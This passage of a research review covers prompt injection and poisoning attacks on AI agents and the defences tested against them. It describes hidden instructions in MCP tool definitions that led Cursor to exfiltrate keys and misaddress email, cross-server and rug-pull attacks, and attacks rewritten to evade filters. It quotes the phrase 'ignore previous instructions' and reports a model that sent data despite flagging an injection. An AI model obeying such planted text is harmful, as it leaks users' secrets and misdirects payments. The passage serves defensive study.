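The full success rate fell to 16.67 percent with the persona and to zero with the audit. The audit was tested in 150 runs, so by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as about 2 percent. The audit also advised against a genuine dataset in three cases, a false alarm rate of 2 percent.

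The comparison with other datasets had the largest effect on the agents' verdicts. A bad result on this check multiplied the odds of a high-risk verdict by about 648, compared with about 145 for statistical anomalies and about 30 each for citing papers and popularity. These figures reflect how the agents combined the five checks into a verdict. Gyevnár and colleagues didn't repeat the audit with any check left out, so it isn't known whether the dataset comparison and the check for statistical anomalies would be enough on their own.

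The experiments also didn't test datasets designed to pass the audit. An attacker could run the same five checks on a poisoned dataset before uploading it and keep revising until it passed. Impossible values are easy to correct. Popularity is easy to fake because three of the four hosting platforms count downloads by the dataset's owner. The comparison with other datasets is harder to defeat because the attacker would have to plant several datasets that agree with one another or choose a question nobody else has published data on.

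Another defence, adding keyword matching to the search, has been tested against attackers who prepared for it. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) used pairs of planted documents that only work together to attack a system that searches by closeness of meaning. Both documents reached the top five results in 19 of 50 attacks, or 38 percent. When Thornton added keyword matching, none of the 50 pairs got through. Attacks that optimised the documents for both kinds of search then succeeded in 20 to 44 percent of trials. Those trials used a sample of 2,000 documents rather than the full 67,941, and planted text has less competition in a small collection, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. The defence's effectiveness also depended on the collection, and on a sample of Wikipedia articles it kept out none of the planted pairs in 25 trials.

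The audit's result of zero would probably not hold against an attacker who had read the paper, but the audit would still make the attack harder, particularly where good independent data exists.

### When the agent has evidence of its own

An agent is much harder to fool when it already has information that contradicts the false claim. Park, Choi and Nam (2026) tested this in *Poisoned Playbooks* with agents that look for ways to exploit software security flaws. These agents read public write-ups in which researchers explain how they exploited a flaw. Park and colleagues planted write-ups that were each built around a false claim, such as that some protection makes a real flaw harmless. Each one took 30 to 60 minutes to write.

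The false claims fell into three groups, based on what the agent could use to refute them. Agents almost never adopted false claims about code they could read for themselves. For claims that a model might recognise as false from its training, adoption depended on the model. Agents adopted nearly all of the false claims about how outside software behaves when it runs, which they could neither see nor recall from training.

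Tests on eleven real vulnerabilities showed the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the false claims about three well-known flaws, including Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a widely used logging library. For flaws that became public after its training data ended, it accepted all seven claims about how the software behaves at run time. The eleventh claim concerned the database Redis. An earlier model had accepted it, but Opus 4.6 rejected it, citing specific knowledge of how Redis works.

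These numbers are small, and Park and colleagues grouped the real vulnerabilities partly by whether the agents adopted the claims, so some of the match between groups and results is circular. In some tests they also withheld correct write-ups, so no correct write-up contradicted the false one. But the difference between old, well-documented flaws and recent ones doesn't depend on the grouping.

Live data has much in common with the recent flaws. The purchasing agent can reject a false statement about its own contract with a dealer because the contract is in the company's database, but it has no similar record to check a false price for this morning's diesel against.

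Two remedies helped in part. Park and colleagues told the agents to separate the claims they could verify from those they couldn't, which cut adoption from 100 percent to about zero on five puzzles where the agents could fall back on the source code. Without such a fallback, the instruction makes an agent more cautious but doesn't give it the right answer. Retrieving several sources also reduced adoption, provided that a correct source existed. None of the agents tried to get the missing evidence themselves, for example by checking which version of a program they were dealing with. A deployer can build in that step, and for the diesel order it could be as simple as checking a second price feed before paying.

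### Defending against several kinds of attack at once

Researchers often test a defence against one method of writing planted texts, though a real attacker can mix methods. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) combined three in *ShieldRAG*: the PoisonedRAG method, a method that rewrites sentences so that the search software ranks them higher, and a method that invents a chain of evidence with official-sounding endorsements.

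The ShieldRAG defence treats the first set of search results only as a source of possible answers. It discards documents that share unusually few or many words with the question, and the model answers the question once from each remaining document. The system then runs a new search for each answer, leaving out the documents it has already used. The model removes unsupported claims from the new results and combines what is left with its own knowledge.

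The table gives results for the small model Llama-3.1-8B on 100 questions from Natural Questions. Each question had five planted texts, and each search retrieved five documents, so planted texts could fill most or all of the first results. Astute RAG and TrustRAG are earlier defences that also draw on the model's own knowledge.

| Method | Correct answer | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 30% | 64% |
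| RobustRAG | 29% | 58% |
| Astute RAG | 64% | 20% |
| TrustRAG | 68% | 13% |
| ShieldRAG | 77% | 5% |
| The model alone, without any documents | 81% | – |

RobustRAG's poor result is expected, because its guarantee requires that planted passages don't outnumber the useful ones. The last row matters more for live data. Under this much poisoning, the best defence, ShieldRAG, scored slightly lower than the same model with no documents, and on the other two question sets it scored within two points of the unaided model. ShieldRAG reached 87 percent without poisoning, so clean documents did improve the answers. It protected the answers largely because the model already knew many of them, and the model wouldn't already know live prices.

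Wei and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the thresholds of the word-overlap filter and could make up to ten rewrites per question. On HotpotQA, this raised the attack success rate from 20 to 27 percent, a difference of seven questions out of 100. They didn't test an attacker who plants further documents for the second round of searches, which seems the obvious next step. ShieldRAG also took 4.6 to 4.9 times as long as ordinary RAG, a delay that matters more for an agent that places orders all day than for one that writes a report overnight.

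### How often it happens

In all these experiments, the researchers planted something before the agent began, so the success rates are shares of attacked runs. The 49.56 percent figure doesn't measure how many research agents have ever read poisoned data. To estimate its own risk, a deployer would also need to know how often people plant text on the subjects its agent looks up and how long that text stays there. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how quickly moderators remove planted comments or how search results change over time. Gyevnár and colleagues say that nobody has yet observed the scenario they describe.

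People do try to plant recommendations on user-written pages. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reported that companies selling peptides had been spamming Reddit's biohackers forum to influence AI answers. After a draft of the deep-research paper became public, moderators of forums about medical supplements reported similar attempts. Zhang and colleagues responded by simulating an attack on 460 questions about supplements. With one planted recommendation, Co-STORM's reports recommended a compound that doesn't exist in 10 percent of all runs, and in 46.5 percent of the runs where the search returned the planted text. People already attempt such attacks on this subject, but the researchers again supplied this one themselves.

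Counting real attacks requires recognising planted text on live pages, and the filters did this poorly even in experiments where the researchers knew which snippets they had altered. A paid recommendation can read exactly like a satisfied customer's. Few reported cases could therefore mean either that attacks are rare or that most go unnoticed.

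## Experiments with hostile tools and the safeguards against them

In the experiments with poisoned pages and datasets, legitimate tools delivered hostile text that a stranger had planted. A tool's operator can also write hostile text, and has more places to put it. One method is tool poisoning, which means hiding instructions in a tool's definition. Invariant Labs, a company that makes security software for agents, published the first public demonstration of it in *MCP Security Notification* on 1 April 2025.

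The company connected Cursor, a coding agent, to a server with a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions for the model to read private files and copy them into a spare input field. The agent complied, and the server received the user's login keys. Cursor had asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog did not show what was in that field.

### What the user sees and what the model reads

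Hostile text or a hostile change can reach the model by four routes, and the user sees little of any of them.

| Route | What the user sees | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a tool's definition | The tool's name, perhaps with a short summary | The whole description, including the hidden part |
| Hostile content in a tool's output | The agent's answer, and the output only if the client displays it | The whole output, as the newest text in its context |
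| One server's definition altering how the agent uses another server's tool | A call to a tool the user trusts | A false rule about the trusted tool, written by the hostile server |
| A rug pull, in which the operator changes a definition after the user has approved it | The old approval, often with no new request | The new definition |

Invariant Labs also demonstrated the cross-server attack by giving Cursor a trusted tool for sending email and a hostile tool for adding numbers. The hostile tool's description contained a false rule about email addresses, and Cursor then sent every message to the attacker, even when the user had named someone else. The attack works even if the hostile tool never runs, so a log of tool calls may list only trusted tools. In the same way, a currency converter's description could change how the purchasing agent fills in a fuel order.

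The agent's reply may not reveal the attack either. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) points out that the usual attack success rate counts harmful calls but doesn't record whether the user could have learned of them from the reply.

A defence against one attack route may not work against another. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) sorts 38 threats to MCP systems by the kind of countermeasure each requires. Poisoned definitions require checks on their text, hostile outputs require isolation inside the agent's context, and rug pulls require cryptographic controls that reveal a change.

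### MCPTox and the models of 2025

Invariant Labs showed that tool poisoning could work, but not how often. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured this using the definitions of 353 real tools from 45 live MCP servers. In each test, they added one poisoned definition to a server's genuine ones and gave the model a harmless request. The attack succeeded if the model then wrote a harmful call to one of the genuine tools. The paper reports 1,348 test cases, although its counts for three types of attack add up to 1,497.

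The average attack success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5 percent, and the highest was 72.8 percent, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Models rarely refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3 percent of cases. Most attacks that failed did so because the model ignored the hidden text. In another 18.9 percent of the failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues counted these cases as failures because such an attack isn't stealthy, but a deployer might well count them as successes for the attacker.

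The most effective attacks kept the user's task but changed one value in it, such as the recipient of an email. They succeeded 46.7 percent of the time, compared with 26.7 to 36.7 percent for attacks that made the agent call a different tool. Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed value is harder to notice because the call still matches what the user asked for.

Results for attacks through tool outputs don't carry over to attacks through tool definitions. Attack texts written for outputs succeeded 0.1 percent of the time against one small model when the researchers put them in definitions, compared with 41.8 percent for texts written for definitions. An output is the newest text in the context when the model reads it, whereas a definition is one of many and may not seem relevant to the current request.

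*MCPSecBench* (2025) tried 17 types of attack on Claude, OpenAI and Cursor, and its server-side attacks succeeded more than 75 percent of the time on each. Some newer models are much more resistant.

### Eighteen models in July 2026

In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) let the agents actually run their tools. They planted a secret in the agent's files, connected the agent to an honest server and a hostile one, and set up a third server to receive stolen data. The experiment covered 9,720 combinations of 18 models, 45 attack scenarios and 12 software set-ups.

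The attack succeeded in 2,113 (22.9 percent) of the 9,215 combinations that produced a verdict. The secret reached the third server in 255 (2.8 percent). This lower figure understates the danger, because in many scenarios the agent called a dummy tool that recorded the call and sent nothing on. The 22.9 percent can't be compared directly with MCPTox's 36.5 percent, since the attacks and the scoring differ.

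The choice of model made the largest difference.

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

In MCPTox, more capable models were often easier to attack because they followed the hidden instructions more faithfully. This is no longer generally true. Anthropic's newer models resisted far better than its older ones, while Mistral Large 3 did worse than its predecessor, at 43.7 against 21.6 percent. Shaikh and Montaruli attribute most of the variation to how much each company trains its models to resist. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5.5 reports that it was similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported, but more likely than earlier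 models to follow malicious instructions in at least some settings.

Low attack success rates don't guarantee resistance to new attacks, because the 45 scenarios came from published techniques and similar ones may have been in a model's training data. Recognising an attack also didn't always stop it from succeeding. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection but still sent the data.

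### What the framework changes

An agent framework, such as LangChain, is ready-made software that does the client's work between the model and the tool servers. Shaikh and Montaruli tested eleven frameworks and, for comparison, OpenAI's interface without a framework. They also read the frameworks' code and found that all eleven passed tool descriptions to the model without checking them.

Eight of the eleven had attack success rates between 23.4 and 26.1 percent, about the same as the plain interface's 25.3 percent. The other three differed for reasons unrelated to any deliberate defence:

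- Pydantic AI had a rate of 16.6 percent because it refuses to load two tools with the same name, which stopped 14 of the scenarios before the model read anything.
- AG2 had a rate of 4.6 percent because it rarely completed the outgoing calls that the model had written.
- smolagents had a rate of 34.4 percent, probably because it presents tools to the model as program code and checks calls very little.

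For particular models, the differences are larger than these averages show. Llama 4 Maverick's rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across the eight similar frameworks and the plain interface, so deployers should test the model with the framework or interface they will use. The researchers' set-up also affected the comparison, because for five frameworks they merged the two servers' tool lists themselves and kept the hostile definition when two tools had the same name.

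The companies and projects behind this software mostly consider the problem someone else's responsibility. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of MCP's software kit pointed to the host application's review of tool calls, while LangChain replied that its library should pass information on unchanged. Microsoft, which makes AutoGen, and the company behind Haystack treated tool servers as trusted. This leaves deployers to add their own safeguards.

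### Scanning definitions

A scanner checks each tool definition before it reaches the model and rejects suspicious ones. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that checks for encoded text, descriptions longer than 500 characters, and wording that resembles instructions. It rejected 20 of the 45 attack scenarios, but also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2 percent). Six of those mentioned another tool for a good reason, such as recommending it for a different kind of file.

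Only the wording check detected any attacks. The others got through because they used another language, phrased the instruction as a company policy, or put it outside the description. A scanner that looks for hidden instructions will also pass a description that only exaggerates a tool's merits so that agents call it more often.

The researchers didn't measure how many tasks an agent would fail because the scanner had removed a tool. They also didn't write the 45 scenarios to evade this scanner, so a determined attacker would probably do better. They cite another team's automated method that succeeded 84.2 percent of the time with poisoned definitions while evading detection.

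### Hashing an approved definition

Hashing protects against rug pulls. When the deployer approves a tool, the client computes a hash of the tool's definition, a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the definition changes. The client recomputes the hash each time it fetches the definition. If the hash has changed, the client blocks the tool and asks for approval again. Invariant Labs recommended this in its original notice.

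None of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined hashed tool definitions to detect edits. They propose hashing as a defence but didn't test it, so they have no measurements of its effect on attacks or completed tasks. The basic mechanism hardly needs an experiment, because comparing hashes will catch any edit to the text they cover. In *Where Does MCP Security End?*, Krakauer and Schaad (2026) propose judging such a safeguard by whether an ordinary software test can prove that it works and whether an attacker can get around it without finding a bug in it. Hashing does well on both criteria as long as its only job is to detect edits to the definition.

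The fingerprint has to cover the input format as well as the description, since either can contain hostile text. The client must also store the fingerprint between sessions, because all twelve set-ups fetched the tool list no more than once per session.

Hashing can't protect a deployer who has already approved a hostile definition. It also doesn't detect when an operator changes the code or data behind an unchanged definition. A signature would confirm who published the definition but would leave both gaps. The main drawback of hashing is the extra approval requests it creates whenever honest operators edit their definitions. People who receive many such requests may stop reading them.

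Hashing one tool's definition also doesn't show how it will affect another server's tools. Krakauer and Schaad note that a tool server has no information about the other servers connected to the same agent, so even a careful operator can't prevent a cross-server attack by securing only its own server. The deployer has to put the check in the client or in a gateway, a program that all the agent's tool traffic passes through. Their conclusions rest on analysis and a case study of one company's file-transfer server, not on attack experiments.

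### Running tools in a sandbox

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, settings and network addresses a program can reach. A poisoned currency converter in a sandbox might still influence the model, but its own code couldn't open the company's customer list.

*MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) inspects tools in controlled runs before adoption. The software places unique marker strings in files, settings and inputs, runs the tool, and looks for the markers in any output that a model would read. If a marker from a private file appears there, the tool has exposed that file's contents.

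Coverage was the main difficulty. Only 35 of 100 public code repositories completed a basic run. In a more thorough second pass, the software ran 33 of those 35 again and found exposures in 12. An exposure doesn't prove malice, because an honest file reader is supposed to return what is in a file. A tool can also hide the marker by encrypting or compressing the data, so a clean result doesn't prove that the tool is safe. Some runs used the tool's original program outside the strict sandbox, and Tan and colleagues recommend adding an operating-system sandbox for those.

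They didn't measure whether sandboxing reduces successful attacks on a complete agent or how many tasks it prevents. AG2's low attack rate suggests that limits on execution can help, although its limits were accidental. A sandbox doesn't remove hostile text from a tool's definition, and it can't stop a harmful action that uses a permitted tool. The deployer also can't sandbox a tool that runs on the supplier's machines, as live price feeds and ordering services usually do.

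### Seven defences on the same tasks

An attack can make a purchasing agent use the wrong amount or recipient without changing its task. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 90 cases set in office work, software maintenance and an online marketplace. In one case, an agent has to refund a buyer for a damaged item. The user tells the agent to base the refund on the order record, which allows $899.99, but the buyer's evidence lists $1,074.99 as the correct amount.

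The researchers wrote several versions of each attack, all aimed at the same harmful result. Some were direct instructions to the agent, while others were false rules, false warnings about consequences or false statements of fact. The researchers tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5, against these attacks with no defence and with seven different defences.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
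|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.0% | 95.3% | 83.7% |
| Spotlighting | Marks tool output as outside data | 15.6% | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% | 98.5% | 89.4% |
| DRIFT, filter only | Removes instructions that conflict with the request | 6.6% | 98.0% | 93.3% |
| DRIFT, complete | Adds a planned order of tools and a checklist of inputs | 7.0% | 88.9% | 83.4% |
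| Progent | Enforces rules, written by a model, on tools and inputs | 15.4% | 74.9% | 65.0% |
| ARGUS | Allows a call only if the request or unsuspicious content supports it | 9.8% | 78.9% | 69.8% |
| CaMeL | Allows only trusted sources to set important inputs | 1.3% | 13.3% | 13.9% |

Rules about which tools an agent may use blocked few harmful calls, because those calls used a tool that the task needed. In a closer analysis of two models, Progent and the complete DRIFT system blocked between 0 and 9.7 percent of the harmful calls the agents tried to make. The rules also interrupted legitimate work, and Progent lowered task completion by about 20 percentage points when there was no attack.

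When the two models resisted an attack with no defence in place, they cited the source named in the user's request about 99 percent of the time. This suggests that a deployer should say which record decides an amount. But all 90 cases include such a statement, so the experiment can't show how much difference it makes.

### Filters and attackers who adapt

The DRIFT filter had the best results among the defences that left most tasks intact. It reads each tool result before the agent does and removes text that seems to redirect the task. On the two models examined closely, it completely removed 78 to 85 percent of the attacks that told the agent what to do, but only 26 to 34 percent of those that misstated a fact or the meaning of a displayed value. Misstatements such as "the authorised total is $1,074.99" look like ordinary data. The filter also removed legitimate content in 1.1 to 4.8 percent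 of runs.

Zhang and colleagues then rewrote the attacks, for up to three rounds, to evade a separate detector. Direct commands remained among the easiest attacks to detect. But the rewrites weren't aimed at the DRIFT filter, so this was a fairly mild test against an attacker who adapts.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran much harsher tests than the original ones on 12 defences against either prompt injection or users who try to make a model break its own rules. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. The researchers designed attacks for each defence, used large amounts of computing power, and held a contest with more than 500 people. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

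Spotlighting and Sandwich, which had let through as few as 1 percent of standard attacks, let through more than 95 percent of the adapted ones. Of four filter programs, three failed more than 90 percent of the time and the fourth failed 71 percent. The automated attacker had an advantage because it had access to each filter's score and could try again. A hostile tool operator wouldn't normally see the deployer's filter scores, but three of the four filters are not proprietary, so the operator could practise on a copy. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against crude attacks.

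These tests used models from 2025, but they show that a low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop an attack designed for it. *AttriGuard* (2026) describes a better test, in which the attacker receives a description of the defence, learns from its responses and has 200 attempts at each case.

### Tracking where each value came from

In data-flow tracking, a program outside the model labels each value with its source and keeps the label as the agent works. Before a consequential call, such as a payment, the program checks whether the sources of the amount and the recipient are allowed to set them. This check doesn't depend on recognising hostile text, and a persuasive sentence in a web page can't change a label because the program, not the model, assigns it.

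CaMeL works this way, and its 1.3 percent attack success rate was by far the lowest. But when nobody attacked, it completed only 13.3 percent of the tasks, compared with 95.3 percent for the agent without a defence. Strict rules about sources probably stopped so many tasks because the benchmark often requires values that the agent discovers while working. Zhang and colleagues wrote the rules and trust labels for their own test, and rules written for a narrower job might block less.

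CaMeL's attack success rate is also low partly because its agents completed few tasks. Dividing each defence's attack success rate by its completion rate under attack gives about 9 successful attacks per 100 completed tasks for CaMeL, 7 for the DRIFT filter and 20 for the undefended agent. This comparison is rough because an attack can succeed in a run where the task fails. It also favours DRIFT, since attackers who adapted to a filter would probably raise its figure, whereas rewording an attack doesn't change where a value came from, which CaMeL tracks. None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke used data-flow tracking, so their results don't show how well it would withstand adaptive attackers.

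The method also can't detect errors in a trusted source. If the rules allow the order record to set a refund, a mistake in the record carries over to the payment.

### A false bank account number

Suppose the purchasing agent has chosen a dealer and has to pay €24,000 for the 30,000 litres, at €0.80 a litre. It asks the ordering service for the dealer's bank details. The company trusts this service, but someone has broken into the dealer's profile there and replaced the account number. The reply has the right format and contains no instructions.

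| Safeguard | Would it stop the payment? |
|---|---|
| Scanning definitions | No, the ordering tool's description is honest |
| Hashing definitions | No, the definition hasn't changed |
| Filtering outputs | Probably not, the reply is an ordinary account number |
| Sandboxing | No, the agent is allowed to make payments |
| Rules on which tools to use | No, the task requires a payment |
| Data-flow tracking | Only if the ordering service isn't allowed to set the account number |
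| A list of approved accounts for each dealer | Yes, if the false number isn't on the dealer's list |

The result for data-flow tracking depends on which source the company treats as the authority on bank details. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between prompt injection, in which a source influences a decision it has no authority over, and misinformation, in which a source is wrong about something it does have authority over. If the company relies on the ordering service for account numbers, the false number is misinformation. To detect it, the company needs independent evidence, such as a call to the dealer on a phone number it already has.

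It is better to make the company's own supplier record the only permitted source of account numbers. The ordering service can propose a dealer and a price, but the payment program looks up the account number itself. This rule should be built into the payment program, not just written in the agent's instructions. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) lists relying on an agent to restrict itself as a common mistake among tool developers, and recommends that the server check sensitive inputs, such as recipients and wallet addresses, against approved lists.

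Hao and Tan's experiments also show that an image can supply a false destination. Attacks succeeded in 31.9 percent of 2,579 runs and in 38.7 percent of those that used images, such as a scanned document. In one traced example, a destination taken from an image reached the final call, and a version of the server with stronger checks blocked it. The same checks would apply to an account number on a scanned fuel invoice. They didn't report how much such checks lower the overall attack success rate.

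For a company that buys diesel once a week from a few known dealers, this rule should be much less burdensome than applying CaMeL to everything the agent does. The company would need a person to approve the first payment to a new dealer and any change of account. It would also have to stop the agent from editing the supplier record, or an attacker could have the agent save a false account number there and pay it later.

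## Surveys of public tool servers and how often they change

In those experiments, researchers wrote the hostile tool definitions themselves. Surveys of public tool servers can show how common such definitions are in practice, and how long a server stays unchanged after a deployer approves it.

Most of the surveys start from the official MCP registry. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, found that it grew from 16,548 servers on 14 July 2026 to 24,135 on 22 August. About half of the August servers were available only as remote services, so a deployer couldn't inspect the code that was running.

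### Kraishan's census

For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) downloaded the whole registry in August 2026, when it listed 21,643 servers, and fetched source code for 14,353 of them. A scanner then searched the code for 31 patterns in eight classes of fault. The scanner only matched text, and Kraishan did not run or contact the servers.

Matching text produces false alarms, so Kraishan labelled 414 results by hand. Of these, 294 were flagged findings, 42 from each of seven classes, and 120 were files that the scanner had passed. Precision is the share of flagged findings that were real. For command injection, a fault that lets an outsider's input run as a command on the server, it was only 7 in 42. Kraishan used precision to correct the share of servers flagged:

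corrected prevalence = observed prevalence × precision

1.06% × 7/42 = 0.18%

The scanner flagged 152 servers for command injection, and on this estimate only about 25 of them had the fault.

| Fault | Servers flagged | Observed | Precision | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated exposure | 1,373 | 9.57% | 0.71 | 6.83% |
| Library versions not fixed | 425 | 2.96% | 0.93 | 2.75% |
| Fetching any address a caller supplies | 191 | 1.33% | 0.71 | 0.95% |
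| Command injection | 152 | 1.06% | 0.17 | 0.18% |
| Broader access than needed | 127 | 0.88% | 0.24 | 0.21% |
| Careless handling of passwords and keys | 99 | 0.69% | 0.38 | 0.26% |
| Passing on a caller's credentials | 98 | 0.68% | 0.79 | 0.54% |
| Tool poisoning | 0 | 0% | Not measured | – |

The most common serious fault is unauthenticated exposure, where a server accepts connections from any network, has its login check switched off, or answers requests from any website. A stranger may then be able to use the server's tools or reach the data behind them.

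The correction removes false alarms but doesn't add faults the scanner missed. Kraishan found a real fault in 2 of the 120 files that the scanner had passed, or 1.7 percent. He considers this small, but if the same share of all the unflagged files contained a fault, that would be about 4,000 files, which isn't small next to the figures in the table. Both misses involved passing on a caller's credentials, for which the scanner flagged only 98 servers. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but the true rates could be well above the corrected ones.

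Popularity is a poor guide to which servers are safe. A project's count of GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, had almost no correlation with its number of findings. Popular servers did somewhat better once Kraishan allowed for the size and age of their code, but all the visible features together explained little of the difference between servers.

Live tests gave a much higher figure for weak access control. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested 414 internet-facing servers and found that 91.8 percent lacked OAuth, a standard system for controlling who may use a service. Some of these servers used other credentials, however, and much of the result comes from the sample, which included only servers that didn't require a login to connect. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contacted a random sample of 1,000 remote servers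 from the registry and found that 292 required credentials.

### How often scanners are wrong

Other scanners raise far more alerts than Kraishan's. Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, collected 64,611 servers and found that existing scanners rated 96.89 percent of them risky. Fewer than half of the alerts the researchers checked by hand were correct, and the scanners often disagreed with one another.

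An AI scanner can still produce mostly false positives. In *Hunt Them All*, published by the security company Trend Micro, Oliveira and Fiser had an AI agent read the code of more than 19,000 repositories. It reported 17,558 vulnerabilities, and a second pass cut these to just over 15,000. A different model reviewed a random sample of 2,287 of those and kept 438. The researchers confirmed 93 by hand, which is 21 percent of the reports the model kept and 4 percent of the sample.

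Oliveira and Fiser then multiply that 4 percent by 19,000 repositories to estimate that about 770 are vulnerable. But the 4 percent is a share of flags, not repositories. Applying it to the 15,000 flags gives roughly 610 vulnerabilities, and some repositories probably contain more than one.

A scanner can do much better when it has to show how each fault could be exploited. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) combined an AI model with checks against the source code, and had the model outline an attack for every fault it reported. They tested 150 of the reports in a sandbox and confirmed 124, or 83 percent.

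Their scanner also looks for tools that are dangerous only in combination. For example, one tool writes files, and another runs commands but refuses any containing "rm", the command for deleting files. An attacker can use the first tool to write "rm" into a script and the second to run the script. But Zha and colleagues assume that the server's operator is honest, so their high precision doesn't show how well a scanner detects poisoned definitions.

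### What finding no poisoned tools means

Kraishan's scanner found no tool poisoning in 14,353 servers, and Kraishan calculates from this that the true rate of overt poisoning is at most 0.027 percent. That denominator is too large, because the scanner checks tool definitions for poisoning and recovered definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories. With 4,238 as the denominator, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 0.09 percent.

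Even that limit covers only hidden instructions that the scanner would recognise, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions or to conceal something from the user. Kraishan didn't measure how many poisoned definitions the scanner would miss, and other scanners have done poorly in tests. In *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), the scanner mcp-scan detected 4 of 120 malicious servers that the researchers had built, although many of the attacks weren't in a tool's description. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's scanner, which did no better than chance, flagging 15.9 percent of sessions with a tampered server and 16.3 percent of those without one. It missed hidden instructions that used unfamiliar wording, and it couldn't detect changes made only to a tool's code.

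A remote server may also send something different from what is in its published repository. An operator could publish a harmless tool definition but serve a poisoned one, perhaps only to certain customers, and a survey of source code would miss it.

The poisoning flags reported in some surveys are weak evidence. Padilla's software flagged 47 of 414 servers for poisoning, but Padilla hadn't yet measured how many flags of each kind were correct. *AgentBound* (2025) cites an earlier study in which a scanner flagged 5 percent of 73 servers. Lusk (2026), in *The MCP Threat Model Has a Blind Spot. 1,139 Servers Prove It*, checked all seven flags from a scan of 1,139 servers and confirmed none. Two came from security tools that contained the phrase "ignore previous instructions" because they search for it, and one came from a harmless parameter described as "Pass chat history".

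Crude poisoning like that in the public demonstrations therefore seems to be rare in published code, but the surveys can't rule out disguised or targeted attacks. A haulage company also can't infer much from a low average about the ordering service it uses, since one hostile supplier would be enough to cause harm.

### Changes under the same name

Kraishan also compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. Of these, 51.1 percent had changed at least one of the three things the registry records for each version: the server's description, its software packages and its endpoint (the web address where a remote server receives requests).

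In 40.6 percent, at least one change was silent, which Kraishan defines as a change in meaning or destination while the server's identifiers stay the same. Nine in ten of these servers had a rewritten description. Because the registry limits a description to 100 characters, many silent changes may be as minor as a better-worded summary.

A change of endpoint matters more. There were 370 servers that had kept their name but moved their endpoint to a different host, and the protocol doesn't notify clients that have already installed the server. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. A deployer can protect itself by recording the host when it approves a server and having the client ask for approval again if the host changes.

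Servers with a silent change had 2.96 times the odds of a serious finding. Kraishan suggests that hasty development causes both, which would make frequent change an easily checked warning sign. But the comparison doesn't adjust for the amount of code or its age, both of which are associated with more findings. It also counts every flag the scanner raised, including false positives.

### From a daily rate to a monthly one

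A deployer that has approved a server needs to know how soon the server is likely to change. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) followed the registry for 89 days, from 30 April to 28 July 2026. Up to six times a day, Bharti hashed each server's whole registry entry and, separately, its description.

The median rate of change was 1.465 percent of servers a day. When Bharti followed the same servers for 30 days, only 11.9 percent had changed, and three groups from separate 30-day periods gave 11.4, 11.9 and 12.3 percent. Compounding the median daily rate would give a much higher figure of 35.8 percent, since the chance that a server goes 30 days without a change would be 0.98535^30, or 64.2 percent.

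Compounding a daily change rate assumes every server is equally likely to change each day. Suppose 15 of 1,000 servers change daily. If a random 15 change each day, about 36 percent of the servers will have changed at least once after 30 days, but if the same 15 change every day, only 1.5 percent will have.

Among the 18,748 registry servers that Bharti observed for long enough, 75.2 percent never changed, while the 5 percent that changed most accounted for 61 percent of all changes. Some publishers release new versions habitually. New servers also change more than old ones. In a group that Bharti followed for ten weeks, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 servers a day in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth.

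### Half of the servers or a fifth

Kraishan's 51.1 percent and Bharti's 11.9 percent seem to conflict, but they describe different servers over different periods.

| Share that changed | Servers counted | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 51.1% | Kraishan's 8,900 servers with more than one version | Up to 11 months |
| 21.0% | All 21,643 servers in Kraishan's census | Up to 11 months |
| 24.8% | Bharti's 18,748 servers | Up to 89 days |
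| 11.9% | Servers that Bharti followed from the start of a 30-day period | 30 days |

Kraishan counted 4,547 changed servers. These are half of the servers with several versions but only about 21 percent of the whole registry, because most servers had only one published version, which left nothing to compare. The 21 percent figure is close to the 24.8 percent of Bharti's servers that changed at some point.

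The two figures are close partly by coincidence. Kraishan's histories are longer, but Bharti counted a change in any field of the entry. The 30-day figure is the most useful of the four for a server that a deployer already uses. Descriptions alone change more slowly, at 3.3 percent of servers in 30 days.

### Re-auditing the servers that change most

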